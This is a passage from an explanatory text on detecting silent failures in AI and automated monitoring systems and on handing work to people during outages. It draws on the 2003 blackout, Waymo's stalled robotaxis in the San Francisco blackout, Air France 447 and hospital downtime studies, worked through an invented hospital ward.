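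The team plans to randomise 800 patients and expects to publish results in early 2028. Even a clear success would not show whether the missing-data rules work, because the intervention group gets the chatbot, monitor, risk scores and nurses' calls together. Salini and colleagues plan to record the reasons for missed check-ins. If they compare those reasons with later complications, they could find out how often a missed check-in was an early sign of one, and use that to decide how long a nurse should wait before calling.

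## Detecting a failure that raises no alarm

Some failures, unlike a missed patient check-in, leave no gap in the record that anyone notices. One of the best documented began in an electricity control room. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's early stages to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

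FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm when equipment changed state or a reading crossed a limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until they overflowed its buffers. The rest of the system went on collecting correct data and sending them to neighbouring organisations. FirstEnergy could have set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm program, but had not.

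| Time | What happened | What reached the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nothing |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that had briefly switched off | The call, which an operator dismisses because the control room has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the backup takes over the stalled program | Nothing; the system pages the IT staff |
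| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Nothing; the system pages the IT staff again |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics show every process running | Nothing, and the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and fail | No alarms, only phone calls |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working | |

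The alarms had been out for 88 minutes by then, and the blackout began less than half an hour later. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or afterwards. The other operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good order, and relied on outdated information about it to discount what callers told them. Pens on the control room's paper charts were drawing straight lines because the computer kept repeating the last valid value, but the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

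The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the fault was in software compiled from about four million lines of code. Nobody can test every path through a program of that size, so its users need a way to notice when it stops. But NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body responsible for the grid's reliability, blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including their failure to keep trees away from the lines, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause.

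The alarm program used fixed rules, not AI, but operators can make the same mistake with an AI system because it came from how they used the alarms. They had too many readings to watch, so they relied on the software to pick out the important ones. When the program stopped working, they saw no alarms, just as they would have if the grid had been running normally.

### How often failures stay silent

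Nobody has reliable figures on failures that raise no alarm. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Across all 36 incidents, including those that set off alerts at once, the median time to detection was 72 hours. For infrastructure failures, none of which was silent, the median was 2 hours.

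A hospital or utility can't use the 53% figure to estimate what share of its own failures will be silent. Incidents reach courts and newspapers because they do serious harm. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents, and a second engineer checked the type of failure in 20 of them but not whether the failures were silent. At least one incident, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting scandal, did not involve AI in the usual sense. The sample also can't include failures that nobody has found. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run language models, explains why ordinary bug reports have the same bias. Engineers find and fix the faults their monitoring catches, but a silent fault returns a normal "OK" and passes every health check.

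*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports an eight-week study of a personal assistant that used language models and ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu documented 22 failures that had stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of them. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. In one case, a bug saved an error page in place of news meant for the language model, which turned the page into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu studied only silent failures in one system, so the study helps explain how they arise but can't show how common they are.

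Larger organisations also depend on people noticing failures. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Teams in six sessions tracked statistics about their models' predictions, but participants in only one mentioned tracking whether the stored inputs were up to date. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Relying on colleagues is a weak safeguard on a ward at night, where two nurses have little time to study the model's output.

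### Heartbeats

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal whose absence shows that a component or link has failed. In the invented hospital, the remote service could send the gateway a short message every minute, and the gateway could sound a buzzer on the ward if several messages in a row didn't arrive. The buzzer has to be on the ward because the remote service can't report a broken link over that same link.

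The hospital has to decide how many missed heartbeats should set off the buzzer. Suppose the link loses 8% of them, each independently of the others. A false alarm starts when one heartbeat arrives and the next *n* are lost, and there are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the expected number of false alarms a day is

1,440 × 0.92 × 0.08ⁿ

This gives about 0.7 false alarms a day with *n* = 3 and 0.0043 a day, or one every 230 days, with *n* = 5. Waiting two more minutes seems to remove almost every false alarm.

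A hospital that can't wait five minutes can send heartbeats more often. *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (2025), a paper about computers that keep copies of the same data, calculates how many are needed. If a share *p* of heartbeats is lost, at least one of *K* arrives with probability 1 − *p*ᴷ. At 8% loss, a probability of 99.999% requires five heartbeats, so a ward that must detect a failure within two minutes needs one every 24 seconds. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), which compares failure detectors on recorded network traffic, reports that going from 10 to 100 heartbeats a second cut the rate of mistaken alarms by 99%, mainly where detection had to be quick. Where detection could be slower, 10 a second sometimes worked as well or better.

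These calculations are wrong if losses come in bursts, as they tend to in practice according to *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009). Suppose the link still loses 8% of heartbeats, but after each loss there is a 90% chance that the next one is lost too. Bursts then last ten minutes on average, and there are about 11.5 a day. The buzzer would sound 9.3 times a day with a limit of three misses and 7.6 with a limit of five. To get back to one alarm in 230 days, the gateway would have to wait for 76 misses, well over an hour.

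Most of those alarms would be justified, because the ward is without warnings during a burst. The hospital should therefore base the limit on how long its patients can safely go unwatched, and improve the link if the buzzer then sounds too often. It can also respond in steps. The 2009 paper describes a detector in which each missed heartbeat raises suspicion. On the ward, the screen could turn amber after three misses and the buzzer could sound after ten. With this link, the buzzer would still sound four or five times a day.

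A heartbeat shows only that the component that sends it is working. FirstEnergy's alarm program was not working during those 88 minutes, but both servers were down for only 14 of them, from 14:54 to 15:08. A heartbeat from whichever server was hosting the program would have looked normal for most of the other 74 minutes.

### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that working software has to keep resetting. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer restarts the computer or switches to a fallback. Unlike a heartbeat alarm, it can act without a network or a person, which makes it useful for a computer in a locked cupboard or at a remote pumping station.

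The software should reset the timer only after it finishes the job the timer is meant to monitor. The ward's local model scores all 40 patients every five minutes, so its program could reset a 12-minute timer each time it has saved all 40 scores. If a separate background process reset the timer instead, the timer would never run out while the model was stuck. At FirstEnergy, the right time to reset such a timer would have been when the alarm program finished processing an event.

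A restart doesn't always fix the fault. FirstEnergy's alarms stayed frozen after the restart at 15:08, and the company and its supplier later concluded that only a complete "cold" restart would have worked. A watchdog should therefore notify someone as well as trigger a restart, especially since a restart can erase safety settings. The notification can also fail silently, as in Wu's system, where a difference between the development and production computers disabled a watchdog's alarm.

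A watchdog also can't catch software that finishes on time with the wrong answer.

### Checks on the data

The pipeline can check whether each reading has passed its age limit and whether its value is physically possible. These checks are easy to run and catch many dead feeds and broken sensors, but they cannot detect a heart rate reading that is stuck at 74 and keeps arriving with new timestamps.

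Checking for repeated values can catch a frozen sensor, but it also causes some false alarms. Suppose a real heart rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the previous reading one time in five. With 40 patients and a reading every five minutes, flagging six identical readings in a row would cause about three false alarms a day. Flagging eight would cause one every eight or nine days, but would take ten minutes longer to detect a frozen sensor. Patients whose pacemakers keep their hearts at a steady rate would need a different rule.

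Data can also go missing while the values that still arrive are valid. One team in Leest and colleagues' study found after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Every remaining record could have passed a range check, so the team needed to count the records as well. A ward can do the same by comparing the number of patients who have recent readings with the number of occupied beds.

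Changes by another team can cause similar faults. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 people who had put machine-learning models into use. At one company, developers had stopped telling the operations team about some of their decisions, to save time. A changed database query then corrupted data without stopping the pipeline, and the interviewee said it could have cost close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic alerts. Another interviewee's team stops the pipeline when data fail a check, so that nobody sees a report based on them. The ward's equivalent is to mark the affected beds "not monitored".

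None of these checks can detect readings filed under the wrong patient's name after an unrecorded bed change, because the readings are still recent, varied and within range.

### Sending known cases through the whole chain

A more complete check is to send the system a case with a known answer and see whether the right alert reaches staff. The ward could create two fictitious patients, in "bed 41" and "bed 42". Once a day, a small device would feed the gateway recorded readings for both. In bed 41 the heart rate climbs from 75 to 115, as in the patient who was bleeding, and in bed 42 it stays at 75. The pager that a nurse carries should receive an alert for bed 41 and none for bed 42. The healthy patient is included because a model that raised an alarm for everyone would otherwise pass the test.

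Sending an artificial event that should trigger an alarm tests the gateway, link, pipeline, model and pager together. FirstEnergy's diagnostics confirmed that the expected processes were running, but nobody checked with the operators that alarms were reaching them again. One such test would have revealed the problem within minutes.

The test has to follow the same route as real readings. If the software handles bed 41 separately, the test may pass while real alerts fail. Nurses can learn to ignore the pager if test alerts are frequent, so the hospital could send a nurse one test alert at the start of each day shift and send hourly test alerts to a spare pager that software checks.

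A test can keep running without testing anything. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and so could not detect a failure. Wu recommends deliberately breaking the system and confirming that each check reports the fault. On the ward, someone could unplug the gateway's antenna before a scheduled test and see whether the missing alert triggers a warning.

Even a good test misses a loose sensor on a real patient, a fault that affects only bed 17, and kinds of deterioration that the recorded cases don't include. It also can't detect a failure that starts a minute after the test ends, so how often the test runs matters.

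### How often to test

Suppose hidden failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* a year, and a test every *T* years finds each one, after which someone repairs it immediately. The average chance that the system is down when a patient needs it is

1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*)

When *λT* is small, this is close to *λT*/2, because a failure goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. The table uses 0.5 hidden failures a year. The last column assumes that the test can't detect 20% of failures and that a yearly inspection finds those.

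| Test interval | Chance of being down when needed | Time down per year | Chance if the test misses one failure in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 78 days | 21% |
| Monthly | 2% | 7.5 days | 6.4% |
| Daily | 0.07% | 6 hours | 4.9% |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests makes the largest difference. After that, making the test catch more failures may matter more than running it more often. A daily test that misses a fifth of failures leaves the system down about 70 times as often as one that finds them all, and running it hourly would barely help.

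Repair time sets another limit. If each repair takes two days on average, the system is down for one extra day a year, or 0.27% of the time. That is four times the downtime left by perfect daily tests. The formula also assumes that patients need the system at random times, so storms make both it and the availability figure too optimistic.

### Watching the model's output

Between tests, the hospital can watch for changes in the number of predictions, the average risk score and the number of alerts. George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, did this at a cancer centre in Texas. The model predicted whether a patient would visit the emergency department within 30 days, and they ran it on live data for 77 days without showing clinicians its predictions.

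In two weeks of May 2022, the number of predictions and the average predicted risk both fell sharply, while a measure of change in the inputs spiked. The feeds from the patient records had partly failed. George and colleagues write that they would probably have missed the failure if they had monitored only the model's accuracy, which they could not measure until the 30 days had passed. Their software set missing inputs to zero, which may partly explain why the average predicted risk fell.

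A change in the inputs doesn't always make the model worse. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. Its inputs looked different in live use, and an update to the records system changed the names of medicines. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model still scored 0.77 for ranking patients, compared with 0.76 on the earlier data. An alarm based on the inputs would have sent someone to investigate a change that did little apparent harm. The live score had a margin of error from 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate loss of accuracy is still possible.

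On a small ward, staff can mistake a failed system for a quiet day. If the ward gets one real alert a day on average, at random times, the chance of a day with no alerts is 37%. The chance of unbroken silence falls below 1% only after five days. If the ward also gets five false alarms a day on average, the chance of even one silent day is only 0.25%. So when a system gives fewer false alarms, staff need longer to tell from its silence that it has failed.

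Gradual changes are easier for a person to judge. Some of the people Shome and colleagues interviewed said automatic alerts weren't enough and someone also had to compare current predictions with those from previous weeks.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

The most direct evidence of a model's accuracy is whether its predictions came true, but this is known only later. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during the study.

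Kopanitsa tracked how well each model ranked patients by risk, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and its *calibration*, which is how closely the predicted risks matched the actual rates. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low relative to the average. Each cell in the table gives three figures: before deployment, in the first six months, and after that.

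| System | Ranking score | Calibration slope | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months while the ranking score barely changed. A hospital that tracked only the ranking score would have noticed the problem much later, although the predicted risks that triggered its alerts were already wrong. The scan system fits this pattern less well because its ranking score also fell early.

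Missing inputs and late data were much more consistently associated with worse calibration than changes in patients' ages or other characteristics were. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, many of the missing inputs were recent vital signs and unfinished laboratory results. The amount of missing and late data changed before calibration worsened or at the same time, and staff could see this without waiting for outcomes. This is a good reason to track the share of missing inputs, but the evidence comes from four systems in one organisation and shows only associations. It also doesn't establish how large a rise should trigger an alarm or how many false alarms would follow.

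In a small hospital with 30 deteriorating patients a month, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 85% would take about five months to distinguish from chance. As with rejected images, patients who deteriorated while the model was unavailable should count as missed.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because if a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the records show a high risk score and no deterioration. Some of the companies that Leest and colleagues studied avoid this problem by not acting on predictions for a small group of customers. A hospital can't ignore alerts for a group of patients, so clinicians have to review a sample of cases and judge whether each alert was justified.

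### A separate checker, and someone to listen to it

A check is of little use if the fault it is meant to catch also disables it. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. In Wu's system, which ran on a single computer, the monitoring script failed on text it couldn't process and was down for seven days.

For the ward, the checker could be a small box with its own battery, buzzer and mobile connection, preferably on a network whose masts have backup power. It should receive a heartbeat from the gateway and a result from each test. If either is missing, it sounds the buzzer and texts the technician. Because the box can also fail, it sends its own heartbeat to an outside service, which telephones the ward if that heartbeat stops.

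A bad storm could still silence all of these. The box should therefore display the time of the last successful test, such as "Test alert received 07:05", and nurses should read it at every handover instead of assuming the system works until they hear otherwise. A blank display or an old time means that the ward is not monitored.

The warning also has to reach people who have time to act on it. FirstEnergy's computers paged the IT staff several times, but the IT staff didn't tell the operators, who needed to start watching the grid by hand. On the ward, the message should go to both the technician, who has to repair the system, and the nurses, who have to start their rounds. If both nurses are busy with an emergency and nobody acknowledges the buzzer within ten minutes, the outside service could call the nurse in charge of a neighbouring ward.

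Too many warnings would use up that attention. Participants in two of Leest and colleagues' sessions complained that broad monitoring caused many false alarms. One team reduced them by responding only when several signals changed together, such as more missing values and a shift in predictions. That works for gradual changes in a model's inputs, but the ward shouldn't wait for a second sign when the system's heartbeat signals stop or a test alert doesn't arrive.

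Staff also need a rule for reports that contradict the screen. FirstEnergy's operators received several such calls, but checked one against the actual state of the equipment only after the neighbouring utility told them that a major line had failed and stayed off. If a visitor says a patient looks grey but the screen shows nothing wrong, a nurse should examine the patient first and then ask the technician to check the system.

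## Handing work to people during an outage

When an oversight system fails, people have to take over its work, usually while doing other work. Two nurses looking after 40 patients can easily check one whose sensor has come loose, but if the whole system stops, all 40 need checking at about the same time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had the same problem during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

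### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote workers answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of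 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars.

Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to its depots.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than the number of cars in the area. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Some stops had other causes, such as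 ordinary congestion. The count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, although a car that stands still for 90 seconds can block a busy junction.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon the car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown, and a dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

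Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy because the city received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo's queues for its cars and for the emergency services were therefore both overloaded, and firefighters moved some of the cars themselves.

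### Why the handover failed

Waymo blames the surge in requests. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, quote a company spokesperson who said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed some confirmations. The later filing lists only the surge as a cause. More staff would have shortened a queue but could not have answered requests that never reached them. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed.

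Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo's account largely supports this view, since the cars that waited for an answer were designed to do so.

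At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo staff said they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. The Voice of San Francisco reported that they suspended the service after the electricity company's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. But suspending a service doesn't clear the streets at once, so an operator has to act well before its staff are overwhelmed. Reports to the city about Waymo's cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

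City officials objected most to the slow hotline and to firefighters having to act as roadside assistance. The hotline had also been slow in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test that plan with the city.

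### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars notified of a regional outage don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights, a Waymo product director said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent most of the queue from forming, but the notice has to reach the cars before the mobile network fails, and it helps only with dark traffic lights.

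Other events have stopped several cars at once since then. On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, some got stuck on flooded streets. Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet early is closer to what Koopman had recommended.

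California has also tightened its rules. Under regulations announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised vehicles. A quick answer doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car. A state bill, SB 1246, would require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions, according to CalMatters. It passed the legislature and went to the governor. Companies would still need enough people to answer.

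These rules are not findings about what went wrong on 20 December. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, had asked Waymo about the stoppages, but the commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, and has no section on the blackout.

### A cautious default that every car uses at once

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible default for a single car, because a minute's delay does little harm, while driving into a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone. Waiting becomes a problem when one event makes hundreds of cars do it.

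Suppose a company has 800 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 8 cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.01% of the time, so 20 remote workers are almost always enough on ordinary days. But in a blackout all the cars can need help for the same reason, so the average from ordinary days is a poor guide to how many workers the company will need.

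In another invented example, 20 workers each take one minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. A blackout across a large fleet then produces 2,000 requests an hour.

| Time since the blackout began | Requests received | Requests answered | Still waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
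| 2 hours | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 80 minutes |

The company would need 34 workers to keep up from the start. If the extra 14 arrived after an hour, the queue would stop growing but barely shrink, and new requests would still wait about 24 minutes. An alert in the first few minutes would let managers bring in the extra staff before a long queue forms, which helps more than adding the same number an hour later.

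Requests may also take longer to answer as the streets fill up. If each one took 90 seconds, the 20 workers would answer only 800 an hour and the queue would grow by 1,200 an hour. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral in a similar way. Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. When this happens, answering requests in order of arrival can waste time, because a car at the back can't move until someone frees the one in front.

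The table uses a constant request rate, but a waiting car makes no new requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. Suppose a company has 800 cars and each needs an answer after every 24 minutes of driving. If all of them are moving, they make 2,000 requests an hour, but the staff can answer only 20 a minute, or 1,200 an hour. Each car therefore gets an answer every 40 minutes, after 24 minutes of driving and 16 of standing still. The queue levels off at 320 cars, or 40% of the fleet, all blocking the road.

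Taking 300 cars off the road would almost remove this queue if requests came at regular intervals. This would help about as much as adding 14 workers, and the company could start immediately if it had somewhere to put the cars. But depots can fail too. Waymo had begun bringing cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power.

So a designer who chooses "stop and ask a person" needs to work out how many machines one event could stop, and what each should do if nobody answers. A car, for example, could pull over after two minutes. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey reports that several companies told the senator their cars often do something like this when they can't reach remote staff in time. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached an adequate safe state.

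### What a person needs in order to take over

A person can get a request immediately and still make the wrong decision. To take over safely, they need time to think, and they need to know that the work is now theirs, what state the process is in and what the AI last did. The Markey report describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

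The crash of Air France flight 447 is a well-documented case of a failed takeover. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its three sets of speed sensors together, a common-cause failure. The autopilot disconnected because it could not work without reliable speeds. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describe what followed in their final report (2012).

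The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots knew at once that the autopilot was off, but they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The crew never identified the stall, although the stall warning once sounded for 54 seconds without a break. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computer treated measurements taken at such low speeds as invalid. When the speed rose, the warning came back. A pilot who correctly lowered the nose could therefore set off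 the warning and think that lowering the nose was a mistake.

If a sensor fails on the ward, a very sick patient's alarm could stop even though the patient hasn't recovered, so the screen should immediately show that bed as "not monitored".

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, with help from an expert system ranging from none to full automation. The system then failed, and they had to decide by themselves.

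People who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Those who had shared the decisions with the system kept more of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from working out the answer themselves to watching the system do it.

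This was a laboratory task, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much time its nurses will lose. But it suggests that showing them the raw readings will not be enough. A nurse who sees a heart rate of 88 also needs to know that it was 75 an hour ago and that the patient had surgery yesterday. People can also lose practical skills over months, but the loss of awareness can affect even an experienced nurse who worked without the system last week.

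### What happened in hospitals without their computers

Hospitals have had to hand work from computers to people many times. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) used internet scans to identify which US hospital services had disappeared from the network. It found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). About a fifth of the affected services directly involved patient care. More than half of the affected services were back within six hours.

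CrowdStrike disputed the study, partly because the scans didn't confirm that the affected networks used its software. The scans also couldn't show how staff coped or whether patients were harmed. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments that day but kept its emergency departments open. Like taking robotaxis off the road, this reduced the work for the remaining staff and equipment.

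Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 about incidents that happened while electronic records were unavailable. Almost half concerned laboratory tests. Staff often had trouble identifying patients or passing on clinical information. In 46% of the reports, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff hadn't followed it, and only 28% described a procedure that had worked. Staff rarely file a safety report when everything goes well, so the procedures probably worked more often than these reports suggest.

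In *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared paper records from outages at two US hospitals with normal operation. Laboratory results took 62% longer on average during outages. That figure is uncertain because the paper records were incomplete, but in interviews staff also described long delays, which they often blamed on incorrect or incomplete forms.

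These studies are a reason to keep the invented ward's paper method very simple. Each bed could have a printed sheet with the patient's name, the last readings and spaces for new ones. The hospital should also time nurses using the sheets, because a check that takes two minutes on a screen may take more than three with a torch and a pen.

Sending patients elsewhere can overload nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a cyberattack disrupted nearby hospitals for about a month. It found that ambulance arrivals rose by 35% compared with the weeks before the attack, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. A hospital that plans to send patients elsewhere or borrow nurses should check whether the same outage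 would affect the place it relies on.

### How many nurses the night shift needs

The one-hour figure for a paper round is right only if both nurses do nothing else. Nurses also have to give medicines, answer call bells and help patients to the toilet. Suppose this takes each nurse 35 minutes of every hour, leaving the two of them 50 minutes an hour in total for checks. A full round of 40 three-minute checks is 120 minutes of work, so it takes 120 / 50 = 2.4 hours.

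If every patient needs an hourly check, the ward needs five nurses (120 / 25 = 4.8). It can manage with fewer if they check the sickest patients most often.

| Risk group | Patients | Time between checks | Checks per hour | Nursing minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 1 hour | 8 | 24 |
| Medium | 12 | 2 hours | 6 | 18 |
| Low | 20 | 4 hours | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | | 19 | 57 |

The two nurses are still 7 minutes short every hour. Over an eight-hour outage, they would fall 56 minutes behind and miss about 19 checks. As with the robotaxis, the backlog grows however hard the staff work, because more work arrives each hour than they can do.

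The ward also needs some spare time, because patients can get worse at any moment. To keep checks to at most 80% of the available time, it needs 57 / 0.8, or about 71 minutes an hour. That would take either a third nurse or a nursing assistant with 30 free minutes an hour, who would raise the total from 50 to 80 minutes. If both nurses had to deal with an emergency, the assistant could still check the eight high-risk patients every hour.

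The third person has to be available even at three in the morning. A hospital could pay someone nearby to be on call and have the failure alarm phone them, so that the nurses don't have to decide whether things are bad enough to ask for help. Until that person arrives, the nurses can postpone tasks on a list the hospital has agreed beforehand, such as restocking cupboards.

The 2.4-hour round also means that the red level on this ward's power-status card should start at 149 minutes of battery instead of 65. That allows 144 minutes for the round and up to 5 for the display to update. If the assistant is there from the start, the round takes 90 minutes and the red level can start at 95.

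### The handover message

Suppose a storm cuts the mains power and the mobile link at 3 a.m., an hour after the patient in bed 12 started to bleed internally. The gateway and the local model have a full battery, which lasts 3 hours 16 minutes. At 3:05 a.m., the gateway could show the nurses this message.

| What the nurses need | Message at 03:05 |
|---|---|
| Notice | Mains power and mobile link down since 03:00. Press to accept. |
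| Current state | Local model running, no laboratory results. Beds 9 and 22 not monitored. |
| What the AI last did | Last alert at 01:20 for bed 30, nurse responded. No alert for bed 12, but heart rate up from 75 to 88 since 02:00. |
| What to do first | Check beds 12, 9 and 22. |
| Time left | Automatic monitoring stops at about 06:16. Start the full round by 03:47. |
| Help | Technician and on-call assistant called at 03:01. No reply yet. |

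The line about bed 12 could matter most. A heart rate of 88 wouldn't trigger a fixed rule, but a nurse who knows about the operation might recognise the rise as a possible bleed. The time left comes from the staffing calculation, so the gateway needs the number of people on duty. If the assistant replies, it can move the start of the round from 03:47 to 04:41.

A pager may show only a few words, so the message should give just the action and the reason, such as "Check beds 12, 9, 22: link down". The full message can go on the ward's screen. The gateway should also print a list of all 40 patients in the order they should be checked, with their latest readings and the times of those readings, because the screen will go blank when the battery runs out.

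One nurse should accept the message by name, and the two nurses should agree on who will check which beds. Otherwise each may think the other is already with the patient in bed 12.

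## Keeping people able to work without the AI

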